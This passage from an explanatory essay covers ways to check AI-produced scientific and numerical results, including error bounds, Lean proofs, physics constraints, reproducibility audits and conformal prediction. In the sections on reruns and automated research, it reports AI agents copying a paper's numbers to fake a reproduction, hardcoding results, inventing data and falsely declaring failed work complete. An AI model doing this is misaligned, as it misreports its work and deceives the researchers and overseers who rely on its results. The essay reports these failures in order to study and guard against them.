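x + 1.0001 y = 2.0001
```

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. The wrong answer x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the top equation exactly and misses the bottom one by only 0.0001. Numerical analysts call such equations ill-conditioned, because a tiny change in the data can cause a large change in the solution. A certificate has to include a limit on this sensitivity.

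In 1948, Alan Turing described a way to check a computed matrix inverse that works however the inverse was produced. If B is a computed inverse of A, the product AB should be close to the identity matrix I. Let q be the size of I − AB. If q is less than 1, the error in B is at most ‖B‖ × q/(1 − q). For a single number, if A = 3 and B = 0.33, then AB = 0.99 and q = 0.01. The bound is 0.33 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0033, which is exactly the difference between 0.33 and 1/3. For large matrices, rounding also affects the calculation of q, but interval arithmetic can give a safe upper limit on q.

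### Proved error bounds

A certificate covers one answer, while an error bound is a theorem that covers every input satisfying its assumptions. Most such theorems assume that each addition or multiplication gives the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most a small number u (about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision).

Programs compute a sum a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ for every entry of a matrix product. Each term goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so rounding affects it at most n times. If each rounding introduces a relative error of at most u, the total error is at most about nu times the sum of the absolute values |aᵢbᵢ|. In single precision, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so for 1,000 terms this bound is about 0.006% of that sum.

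The bound can be large compared with the answer if the terms nearly cancel. For 1,000,000 − 999,999, it allows an error of about 0.24 in an answer of 1. A computer would get this sum exactly right, because single precision can represent whole numbers of this size. A program whose error exceeds the bound is faulty, but worst-case bounds are often this loose, so a program that stays within its bound can still be less accurate than it should be.

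Programs for the same task can also satisfy different bounds. Demmel and colleagues give a matrix-multiplication program an "A" if each entry meets a bound like the one above, and a "C" if the error is limited only relative to the largest entries of the matrices. If one row of the matrix A contains numbers in the millions and another contains numbers near zero, a "C" program may get the results for the small row completely wrong. Good bounds for the parts of a calculation don't ensure a good result either. *Accurate Products, Inaccurate Inverse* (2026) studies a standard method of inverting a matrix by multiplying smaller blocks, in which accurate products can still lead to an inaccurate inverse.

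Numerical analysts have proved many error bounds on paper, but few are in a form that a proof assistant can check. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched about 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib and found 13 about finite precision or the accuracy and convergence of numerical methods. In four widely used collections of Lean problems, one of the 7,091 problems concerned a numerical method. Older proof assistants have somewhat more such results, including proofs that connect an error bound to C code.

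To fill the gap, the same team used AI agents to write VSCL, a library of 1.7 million lines of Lean. It includes material from all 28 chapters of a standard textbook on numerical accuracy. Its theorems build on each other, from the rounding of one addition up to whole matrix products. In a test, an AI agent proved all 60 statements taken from research papers, with or without the library. Access to the library cut the average time by 57% when one major result in it was relevant, but made the agent slightly slower when none was.

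VSCL's bounds don't yet apply directly to programs like those in the contest. They assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the format. In single precision, 10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻³⁰ gives 0, an error of 100%. A compiler may also reorder additions, and chip makers don't fully document how some of their processors round. Someone still has to show that a program running on a real chip meets the assumptions, which Fountoulakis and colleagues list as future work.

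### Bugs outside the proof

A program that has been proved correct can still go wrong if the proof's assumptions are false. The newsletter Computer Things describes informal proofs of binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, that assumed whole numbers of unlimited size. Many programming languages limit whole numbers to about 2.1 billion, so adding two positions in a very long list can overflow and give a negative number. *Automation and Validation* describes verified software for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but the guarantee held only if both aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

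The compression program lean-zip shows what a proof can and cannot establish about code. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built it with Claude Code between February and April 2026, in about 660 AI sessions according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem about lean-zip is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. No set of tests could establish this for every file. But a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it, so the theorem does not guarantee that files get smaller or that other software can open them. According to slides from Lean (2026), lean-zip also passed the test suite of zlib, the widely used library on which it is based.

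*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not know that the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many altered inputs and watch for crashes. After about 106 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside it.

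The memory fault in Lean's runtime described earlier affected every Lean program that used the faulty function. Proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime is correct. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls this kind of difference between the real world and the model of it a "model gap", and uses "requirement gap" for cases where the written requirements leave out something people need.

The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about that code. An archive includes a record of how much data it contains, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the figure. It crashed on a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several billion gigabytes. The ordinary unzip program compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file and safely rejects the file.

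## What can a scientific conclusion be checked against?

Lean can check every step from a theory to a prediction, but it can't check whether the theory correctly describes the world. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) gives a small example. It defines a particle as a positive mass and a velocity, and proves that the particle's kinetic energy, ½mv², is never negative. The theorem holds for everything that fits the definition, but it doesn't show that the definition fits an electron moving at 90% of the speed of light, whose real kinetic energy is about 3.2 times ½mv².

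In empirical science, a proof can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. Scientists test both the premises and the conclusion against general laws, problems with known answers, and data.

### Constraints that every correct result satisfies

A structural constraint is a condition that every correct result of a given kind must satisfy. Checking a result against one usually takes far less work than repeating the derivation. For example, the period of a pendulum is the time it takes to swing across and back. For small swings, the correct formula is 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For larger swings, the period is longer by a factor of about 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the angle of release in radians.

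| Constraint | Requirement | A wrong formula that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent units | The result is a time | √(g/L), which is a number per second |
| Conservation of energy | The pendulum gains as much energy of motion on the way down as it loses in height | π√(L/g), which implies four times as much |
| Symmetry | Releasing the pendulum from the left or the right gives the same period | 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ/16) |
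| Limiting case | The period approaches 2π√(L/g) as the swings get smaller | 2π√(L/g) × θ²/16 |
| Independent method | The formula agrees with a numerical solution of the equation of motion | 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/8) |

Each constraint rules out only some wrong formulas. The formula π√(L/g) for a pendulum's period has the right units, because the missing factor of 2 has none, but it gives a one-metre pendulum a period of about one second instead of two. Conservation of energy rules it out, because a pendulum that swings through the same arc in half the time moves twice as fast and so needs four times the kinetic energy it can gain by falling.

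The last formula in the table has the right units, symmetry and small-swing limit. At a release angle of one radian, or 57 degrees, it gives a period 12.5% longer than for small swings. A numerical solution gives 6.6%, close to the 6.3% from the correct formula. But the numerical solution and the correct formula both ignore friction, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right for a pendulum swinging in water.

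Constraints can establish a result only if they leave a single possibility. If a pendulum's period for small swings depends only on its length L, its mass and gravitational acceleration g, then the period must be a constant times √(L/g) for the units to be consistent. One careful measurement then gives the constant. Constraints are rarely this restrictive, and even here the argument assumes that nothing else affects the period.

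Programmers can check AI-written simulations in a similar way, on problems with known answers. Fung (2026), in *A Reproducible Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks*, did this with programs that an AI system had written from a single prompt. One of them solves Poisson's equation, −∇²u = f, which describes electric potentials and steady temperatures. Fung chose the answer u = sin(πx) sin(πy), calculated the matching f, and checked whether the program could recover u from f on a grid. The error became four times smaller each time the grid spacing halved, as it should with the program's method. If the code had contained a wrong coefficient, the error would have stopped shrinking as the grid got finer.

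Another program estimated how quickly an oscillation dies away. It recovered a damping rate of 0.3499 from noisy artificial data generated with a rate of 0.35. This is good evidence that the fitting works when the data come from the assumed model. Fung notes that the demonstration doesn't cover experimental data that the model fits badly.

### The gluon formula of February 2026

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) combines several constraints to check an AI-generated formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The formula gives a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. The paper studies n gluons, one with the opposite spin orientation to the rest, and includes only the simplest contributions, known as tree level.

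The physicists first worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. The expression for six had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions, spotted a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. OpenAI called this a formal proof, but participants in a Lean community chat thread, *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics* (Huschenbeth, 2026), concluded that it was probably an ordinary written one. A Lean proof would have needed a large body of physics that Mathlib lacks. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the physicists spent a week breaking down the solution and checking the calculations by hand.

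The conjectured formula covers the case in which one incoming gluon decays into all the others. It is a product of n − 2 factors, each of which is half the sum of two signs. A sign is +1 or −1, so each factor, and therefore the whole amplitude, is −1, 0 or 1. Guevara and colleagues checked it in several ways:

- **The Berends–Giele recursion** builds the amplitude for n gluons from amplitudes for fewer. It is equivalent to adding up every possible process at tree level, so it determines the answer completely.
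- **Cyclicity** requires the amplitude to stay the same when every gluon's label moves one place round the circle.
- **The soft theorem** requires the amplitude for n gluons to turn into the amplitude for n − 1, multiplied by a known factor, as the energy of one gluon falls to zero.
- **U(1) decoupling and the Kleiss–Kuijf relations** connect amplitudes in which the gluons come in different orders. For example, the amplitudes for all possible positions of one gluon must add up to zero.

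The amplitude for four gluons shows how such a check works. It is ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄), where s₂₃ is a sign that depends on the momenta of gluons 2 and 3, and the other factors are defined in the same way. Moving every label one place turns s₂₃s₄₁ into s₃₄s₁₂ and s₁₂s₃₄ into s₂₃s₄₁, so the sum stays the same. If the formula mistakenly had a minus between the terms, moving the labels would reverse the sign of the amplitude, and the formula would fail the check.

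Because the proof used the recursion, checking the formula against the recursion by hand could catch mistakes in the proof, but not a mistake in how the physicists had set up the recursion for this case. The other identities follow from general properties of the theory, and a wrong sign or convention in the recursion would probably have produced a formula that violated at least one of them.

These identities could not have replaced the proof, however. They would all still hold if every amplitude were twice as large, because both sides of each equation would double. Checking them therefore cannot reveal a wrong overall factor, just as checking units cannot for the pendulum. Checking against the recursion would reveal it, because the recursion starts from fixed values.

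A constraint can refute a result only where the constraint itself holds, and a reviewer who overlooked this could have rejected the correct formula. The textbook argument that these amplitudes must be zero relies on a choice of reference direction. That choice means dividing by zero when the gluons' momenta satisfy an alignment condition called half-collinear. Guevara and colleagues' formula applies in this case. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), a later paper, derives the usual result of zero for more than three gluons and notes the half-collinear exception.

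The half-collinear alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions. No collider can measure these amplitudes directly, so only mathematical checks are available.

### Machine-checked reasoning from approved assumptions

In November 2026, Medvedev and colleagues proposed a procedure in which Lean checks the reasoning and people review everything else. It has four steps:

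1. An AI agent receives a question in ordinary language, chooses a mathematical model and lists the assumptions it has added.
2. The agent writes the argument in Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. It can look up literature and ask for more information along the way.
3. A scientist reads the assumptions and conclusions, which the system extracts from the Lean code.
4. If the scientist rejects any of them, the agent revises the argument and submits it again.

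Medvedev and colleagues tried this on four questions with two agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, working separately. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and the scientist had to read 16 to 97 of those lines. Each argument needed one to six rounds of human review.

One question was when to add salt to a litre of water to make it boil soonest. One agent assumed about 20 to 50 grams of salt, the other exactly 10 grams, and they described the heat capacity of salt water differently. Both proved that adding the salt immediately is no slower than waiting. A reader who doubts one agent's assumptions can therefore still accept the answer, unless the doubt is about something both agents assumed, such as a constant heat supply.

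The agents agreed less closely on how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Both assumed a 20 °C room and the same law of cooling, but Claude's model left out the heat stored in the mug and gave about 22 minutes, while GPT's included it and gave 30 to 32. Timing a real cup with a thermometer would settle the question faster than any further proof.

In the hardest task, nearly all the risk of error came from the assumptions. The agents had to estimate how many fish live in an unstudied lake without catching any. They could request surveys, whose results came from a simple simulation. Estimating the population from a survey requires an assumption about how likely the survey is to detect each fish. If a survey detects 400 fish, the lake holds about 4,000 if each fish had a 10% chance of detection, and about 8,000 if the chance was 5%. Lean can confirm the arithmetic in both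 cases, but not which detection rate is right.

Claude proved that the average estimate lies between 5,870 and 5,880 fish under its central assumption about detection. The estimate fell to about 2,830 if detection was easier and rose to about 17,000, six times as many, if it was harder. The proof therefore fixed the estimate to within ten fish only under an assumption that could change it by thousands. GPT's model gave a mean of about 3,388 and an interval from 2,554 to 4,399, which were calculated in the ordinary way rather than proved in Lean. The agents had requested different surveys, so some of the disagreement may come from their data. Lean had accepted both proofs, and a scientist had approved both sets of assumptions. Comparing the estimates with the number of fish in the simulation would test those assumptions, which Lean cannot do.

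The procedure still improves on ordinary prose, because a fish biologist can find the detection assumption in a short list and reject it. But four tasks are too few to show how often a reviewer would approve a bad assumption, and the reviewer has to know both the subject and Lean. Medvedev and colleagues suggest building databases of expert-certified assumptions. These would help with standard assumptions, such as the heat capacity of water, but less with the detection assumption, because how easily a survey detects fish depends on the lake.

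### What formalization can do in physics

Formalization has exposed mistakes in published physics. Krippendorf and colleagues describe a widely cited 2006 paper on an extension of the standard theory of the Higgs particle. Formalizing its argument in Lean showed that its condition for the theory to be stable missed edge cases. In quantum information theory, the original proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma had a gap, and researchers who formalized a corrected proof found further small imprecisions.

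AI coding assistants have also helped formalize the construction of a quantum field in four dimensions and prove that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. That field describes particles that don't interact with each other, so it is much simpler than the theory of gluons.

AI systems are better at proving an already stated theorem than at choosing definitions. Krippendorf and colleagues warn about theorems that are named after a physical law but have definitions that already contain the law. Someone could define force as mass times acceleration and then "prove" Newton's second law, and Lean would accept the proof. Approximations are also difficult, because physics papers often use them without stating when they are valid, and a formal version has to include those conditions.

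Researchers can test a formal definition in physics against structural constraints, such as the symmetries, limits or special cases it should have, much as they can test a definition of prime numbers against known primes. For example, a definition of a pendulum should lead to the period 2π√(L/g) for small swings. Many physics projects accept a new definition only after someone has proved that it meets such constraints.

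Krippendorf and colleagues would not extend the method to every subject. They think formalizing history could do harm by giving an impression of certainty that the method can't provide.

### Checking claims that come from data

When a conclusion comes from data, other researchers can check it in four main ways:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis on the same data | Coding mistakes and invented numbers | Bad data or an unsuitable method |
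| Test the conclusion on held-out data, which the analysis never used | Patterns that exist only in the data used to find them | A bias that affects all the data |
| Fix the analysis plan before seeing the results | A choice of analysis that favours the desired result | A plan that was poor from the start |
| Run a new experiment | Chance findings and faults in the original experiment | A fault that both experiments share |

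Reruns often fail to reproduce published results, even when humans did the research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a 2018 study that requested the data and code behind 204 papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. AI agents make reruns easier. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them, though raising a concern does not confirm an error.

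Agents can also get a rerun wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes projects in which AI-assisted checks found errors that authors then confirmed and corrected in their papers. But it also cites a test in which agents sometimes returned the paper's own numbers when missing materials meant they could not calculate them, which can look like a perfect reproduction. Withholding the paper from the agent would prevent this copying, but in the same test, access to the paper slightly improved overall accuracy. Auditors can instead require a log that shows where each number came from.

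Held-out data and advance plans matter more when an AI system does the research, because it can try so many analyses. Suppose a treatment has no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of seeming to find one. With 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one seems to find an effect is 64%. With 100, which an agent might run overnight, it is over 99%. The held-out data have to stay untouched until the end. If the agent tests each of its 100 analyses on them and reports the best, it has used them to choose the result.

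*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that plans its experiments in advance. The system writes a proposal with a hypothesis and criteria for success, then converts it into an ordered list of experiments. Tang and colleagues chose this design because an agent that both runs and reports an experiment may change the criteria or declare success on incomplete results. A separate program gives the agent one experiment at a time, and another agent checks that the approach matches the proposal. The system also writes up negative results, so readers can see which hypotheses failed.

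A new experiment is the strongest of the four checks because it collects new evidence. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite large replication projects that reproduced 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. Some of the failures may be due to faults in the replications, but these rates show that a single published experiment guarantees little, whether people or AI systems ran it.

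### Errors in papers by automated research systems

Some AI systems now choose a question, run the experiments and write the paper without human help. *Beyond the Text* (2026) lists ways such a paper can differ from its code. The code may contain the reported result as a fixed number instead of calculating it. The paper may name a dataset while the code generates artificial data or uses only a small part of the real one. Sometimes the code runs as described, but its results are much worse than those in the paper.

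Reading the paper alone rarely reveals such faults. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which auditors of AI-run research were right 53.7% of the time when they saw only the manuscript. The sample was balanced, so guessing would have been right about half the time. When the auditors also saw records of the work, their accuracy rose to 81.5%. This is a strong reason to refuse any automated paper without its code and logs, however good the AI review of its text is.

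Several studies have counted errors, and their rates differ because they examined different systems and counted different things:

- **Wrong numbers.** In a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues, also cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, five of 12 experiments failed to run properly. Four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.
- **Conduct under pressure.** The same paper cites a test that put AI systems in situations designed to tempt them into misconduct. Of 231 runs, 34.2% failed or produced flawed work. That rate does not apply to ordinary research.
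- **False reports of success.** Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test of 97 scientific workflows in which the best systems completed 20. In one widely used agent program, three quarters of the failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete.

Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers produced by Tang and colleagues' system. The reviewers judged a few papers strong but repeatedly found narrow experiments, weak methods and problems with research integrity.

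*MLReplicate* (2026) tests whole research systems on tasks drawn from outstanding machine-learning papers. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), automated review accepted 10 of 37 papers the systems wrote, and 59% of the accepted papers contained fabricated or unsupported claims. A share of ten papers must be a multiple of 10%, so the 59% is either a mistake or a share of something else, such as individual reviewers' judgements, and the original study would be needed to tell which.

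Nearly all these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured failure is evidence about one model on one date, and rising scores on repeated tests support this. In one test, where agents must reproduce published results, no system scored above 21% on the hardest tasks in 2024, but a model released in late 2025 reached 78%. The rates above are therefore poor estimates for the best systems of December 2026, though the same kinds of error are still worth checking for.

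In their own experiment, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a field or topic and told them to keep making progress. Most of the work came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Within a few weeks the agents produced material for 45 papers in optimization and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked by September 2026, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

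## How is a result limited to the conditions in which it holds?

If friction is negligible, the small-swing formula for a pendulum's period is accurate to within 1% for release angles up to 20 degrees, but less accurate for wider swings. An engineer can make the formula dependable, without changing it, by stating the 20-degree limit, measuring the angle each time and not using the formula for wider swings. The stated conditions in which a result is supposed to hold are its scope of applicability. An AI system that often fails can be useful in the same way if people can tell which cases are within its scope.

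### Exact and estimated limits

A theorem's hypotheses define its scope exactly. For example, if two whole numbers have no common factor other than 1, anything divisible by both is divisible by their product. The hypothesis is needed, because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. Lean requires a proof of the hypothesis from anyone who applies the theorem, so nobody can apply it to 4 and 6. Proved error bounds for numerical programs are also theorems, so their assumptions limit them in the same way.

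A model fitted to data has no such hypothesis. If a program has learned to predict toxicity from 300 tested chemicals, no theorem establishes which other chemicals it will work for. People have to estimate this, and they can get it wrong. Chemical regulators, medical-device engineers and statisticians have each developed a way to do it.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Regulators often have to judge a chemical that nobody has fully tested. They can use a (quantitative) structure-activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, model, which predicts a property such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed that such a model should have a defined applicability domain, the range of chemical structures and predicted values for which the model has a given reliability. The OECD's *Principles for the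 Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) explain that these models simplify the chemistry, so they work only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms.

Even a valid model can give an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a check of each prediction:

1. **Input.** The assessor confirms that the structure entered into the model represents the actual substance, including any important impurities.
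2. **Domain.** The assessor compares the substance with the applicability domain and with any other limits that the developers list, such as chemical classes to avoid.
3. **Reliability.** The assessor repeats the prediction, looks at how well the model does on similar substances, and considers whether the result makes chemical sense.
4. **Purpose.** The assessor decides whether the prediction is good enough for the regulatory decision at hand.

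Suppose a model's training chemicals have molecular weights between 80 and 400, and a new chemical has a weight of 250 but contains a group of atoms that none of the training chemicals had. Some models predict harm by detecting groups of atoms associated with it. Such a model may classify the new chemical as harmless only because it has no information about this group. Checking only the molecular weight would miss the problem.

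If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor does not use the prediction unless there is a good justification, such as an experiment being technically impossible when the regulator still needs a number. If the substance is near the boundary, the assessor decides based on the reliability check.

The OECD notes that a narrower domain generally improves a model's performance. Developers can therefore easily report high accuracy by excluding the chemicals that the model got wrong. The reported accuracy is convincing only if they set the domain first and then test the model on chemicals that were not used to build it.

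### Credibility for a stated use

Engineers who simulate medical devices also limit what a model may be used for. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for this in 2018, called V&V 40 after "verification and validation". Verification checks that the program solves its equations accurately, and validation compares its predictions with measurements. The standard sets out this procedure:

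1. State the question of interest. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warns against questions as broad as "Is the device safe?"
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role in answering the question and the other evidence that will be available.
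3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could do.
4. Set a goal for each of 23 credibility factors according to that risk. For the number of test samples, the levels might be one sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion.
5. Carry out the tests and judge whether they support this particular use.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied the standard to titanium plates that hold broken ribs together. They simulated a bending test and considered two uses of the same model:

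| | Plates with more holes | Plates with a curved shape |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the simulation | The only evidence | Supports physical tests |
| Influence on the decision | High | Medium |
| Harm from a wrong decision | Medium | Medium |
| Error allowed | 5% | 10% |
| Largest error in the main measurements | 4.7%, on the existing 8-hole plate | 7%, on ten curved specimens |

A 7% error is acceptable when physical tests provide most of the evidence, but it would be too large if the simulation were the only evidence. For the plates with more holes, the simulation predicted changes of less than 0.2%. This is plausible, because the test bends the same short section of every plate and the extra holes only add length. But nobody bent a real 10-hole or 12-hole plate, and Park and Lee say that someone would have to do so before a regulatory decision could rely on the simulation alone. The case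 therefore doesn't yet support using the simulation as the only evidence, which is the more demanding use it was meant to illustrate. Even a successful test would not show how a longer plate behaves on a breathing patient's ribs.

The FDA's own guidance builds on the standard but covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. The FDA's 2025 draft on drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, extends the steps on question, context and risk to AI models.

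### Conformal prediction

The methods above rely heavily on expert judgement. Conformal prediction instead gives a statistical guarantee. It turns any model's single answer into a range or list of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose that a model predicts melting points, and that a chemist has 99 measured substances that played no part in training. The procedure is as follows:

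1. Choose a score that is large when the model is badly wrong. Here it is the difference between the predicted and measured melting points.
2. Calculate the score for each of the 99 substances, which are called the calibration examples.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 12 °C.
4. For a new substance, return every answer whose score would be at most 12 °C. If the model predicts 80 °C, the range is 68 to 92 °C.

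With n calibration examples and a target error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. With eight examples and the same α, 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores, so the method has to return every possible answer.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which means every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. Random draws from one source satisfy this condition. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof. The new substance's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is within the threshold if it takes one of the lowest 90 places, so the probability is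 90%, or higher if some scores are tied. The proof does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model has large calibration errors, so its ranges are wide, but they still have at least a 90% probability of containing the true value.

The 90% guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new cases. For one calibration set of 99 examples, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The rate can also vary between groups. If the ranges are right for 95% of common substances and 70% of rare ones, and a fifth of all substances are rare, the overall rate is still 90%. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the rate for every kind of case except by returning every possible answer.

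This matters when a system uses the method to decide when to abstain. Suppose a medical program returns "ill", "healthy" or both, and passes the patient to a doctor whenever it returns both. Out of 100 patients, it returns both for 50, which always includes the right answer. It returns a single answer for the other 50 and is wrong about ten of them. The 90% guarantee holds, but only 80% of the single answers are right. Anyone who relies on the single answers has to measure their accuracy separately.

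### When conditions change

If new cases differ from the calibration examples, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the melting-point errors follow a bell curve and are twice as large for a new class of substances. The range of plus or minus 12 °C then contains the true value only about 59% of the time, and the output gives no sign of the change.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested five models trained to recognise chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India. The models' answers were meant to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. They did so 80% to 98% of the time for other patients from that hospital, but 21% to 25% of the time for 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

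This was a deliberately harsh test on a small sample. The disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients but only 23.7% of the Boston ones, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values. The results still show that a model can be badly wrong without seeming uncertain. One of the five gave every Boston patient the same diagnosis and was right for 23.7% of them, the same figure it would get by labelling everyone as ill. A rule that referred uncertain cases to a doctor would have referred none of this model's cases. Another model returned no diagnosis for more than half of the patients, which would at least have alerted a careful user.

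The same change can also have very different effects on different models. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight prediction tasks from a company's supply chain. Lee calibrated the models on data from February to July 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later data. The share of prediction sets that contained the true answer fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests for changes in the data raised an alarm in all eight tasks, so they could not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

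A model's dependence on its most important input was a better warning sign. Lee could measure this before using the model, and across the eight tasks it had a correlation of 0.83 with the loss. But it works mainly for one family of models, gradient-boosted trees, and it raised a false alarm about the task where the loss was only 0.1 points.

### A judge agent for AI-written simulations

An AI-written simulation can run without errors and still produce a plausible wrong answer. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, describes a system that checks whether a problem is within its scope before accepting an answer:

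1. A language model turns a request in ordinary language into a specification, with the equations, the starting and boundary conditions, the desired output and the allowed error.
2. A program called the Judge checks the units, whether the conditions are complete and consistent, whether the problem is well posed, and whether the chosen numerical method is suitable and affordable.
3. If a check fails, the system revises its plan up to three times. If it still fails, the system refuses and names the condition that the problem violates.
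4. Otherwise, a language model writes and runs the simulation, and the Judge tests the answer against structural constraints such as conservation laws.

A problem is well posed if it has exactly one solution and a small change in the data changes that solution only slightly. For example, nobody can calculate how hot a metal rod will be in a minute without knowing its temperature now. The Judge correctly rejected a heat problem that gave no starting temperature.

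Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved in their own research. The table gives the number of correct results. Every correct result obtained with the Judge came with an error bound, while none obtained without it did.

| Difficulty | With the Judge | Without the Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Standard | 27 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Frontier | 19 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
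| Total | 64 of 72 | 38 of 72 |

With the Judge, only one of the eight unsuccessful tasks ended in a wrong answer. The system correctly refused three ill-posed problems, refused two ambiguous requests, and ran out of memory on two tasks. The Judge added 26 correct results but only five refusals, so it helped mostly by sending faulty plans back for revision.

The test was reasonably well designed. Before the system ran any of the problems, Yang had fixed the definition of success and a coordinator from outside his company had collected them all. But Yang is the paper's only author and founded the company that develops the system, and he did not formally register the study in advance. The scientists also chose problems they had already solved, which may be easier to specify than open ones.

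The paper reports two undetected wrong answers in 134 cases, or 1.5%, but its list of deliberately difficult inputs contains three that the final check missed. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, while the supplement names Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither discrepancy undermines the large difference between the two columns, but the 1.5% is not a reliable estimate.

The error bounds are valid only if the specification, which a language model writes, describes the right problem. Yang tested 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete requests, and the specification contained wrong equations for four of them. The bounds also measure the distance from the exact solution of the equations, and those equations may not describe the world. Yang's system modelled COVID-19 outbreaks in eight US counties with well-posed equations, and the final check found no problems. Its predictions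 of when the outbreaks would peak were still off by 12.4% on average, against a target of 10%, because the outbreak model could not represent when public-health measures began.

The errors that the checks are known to have missed cluster where a small change in conditions leads to a different kind of behaviour. For example, a thin upright ruler pressed from above stays straight until the force reaches a critical level, then bends to one side. Above that level, a perfectly straight ruler still satisfies the equations, so a simulation can return that solution and pass the checks even though a real ruler would bend. Yang proposes solving each problem again with slightly different inputs and flagging large changes in the solution, but has not tested this.

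### Detecting a wrong boundary

The kidney models and the buckling ruler support the objection that stating a scope only moves the risk of error from the answer to the boundary of the scope. The best reply is to keep comparing predictions with outcomes while the system is in use. If the share of correct ranges falls from 90% to 25%, about 5 of the next 20 will be right instead of 18, and anyone who keeps count will notice. Smaller changes take longer to detect. A user needs about 250 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Monitoring also comes too late if outcomes take years to appear, or if the first failure is a disaster such as a bridge collapse.

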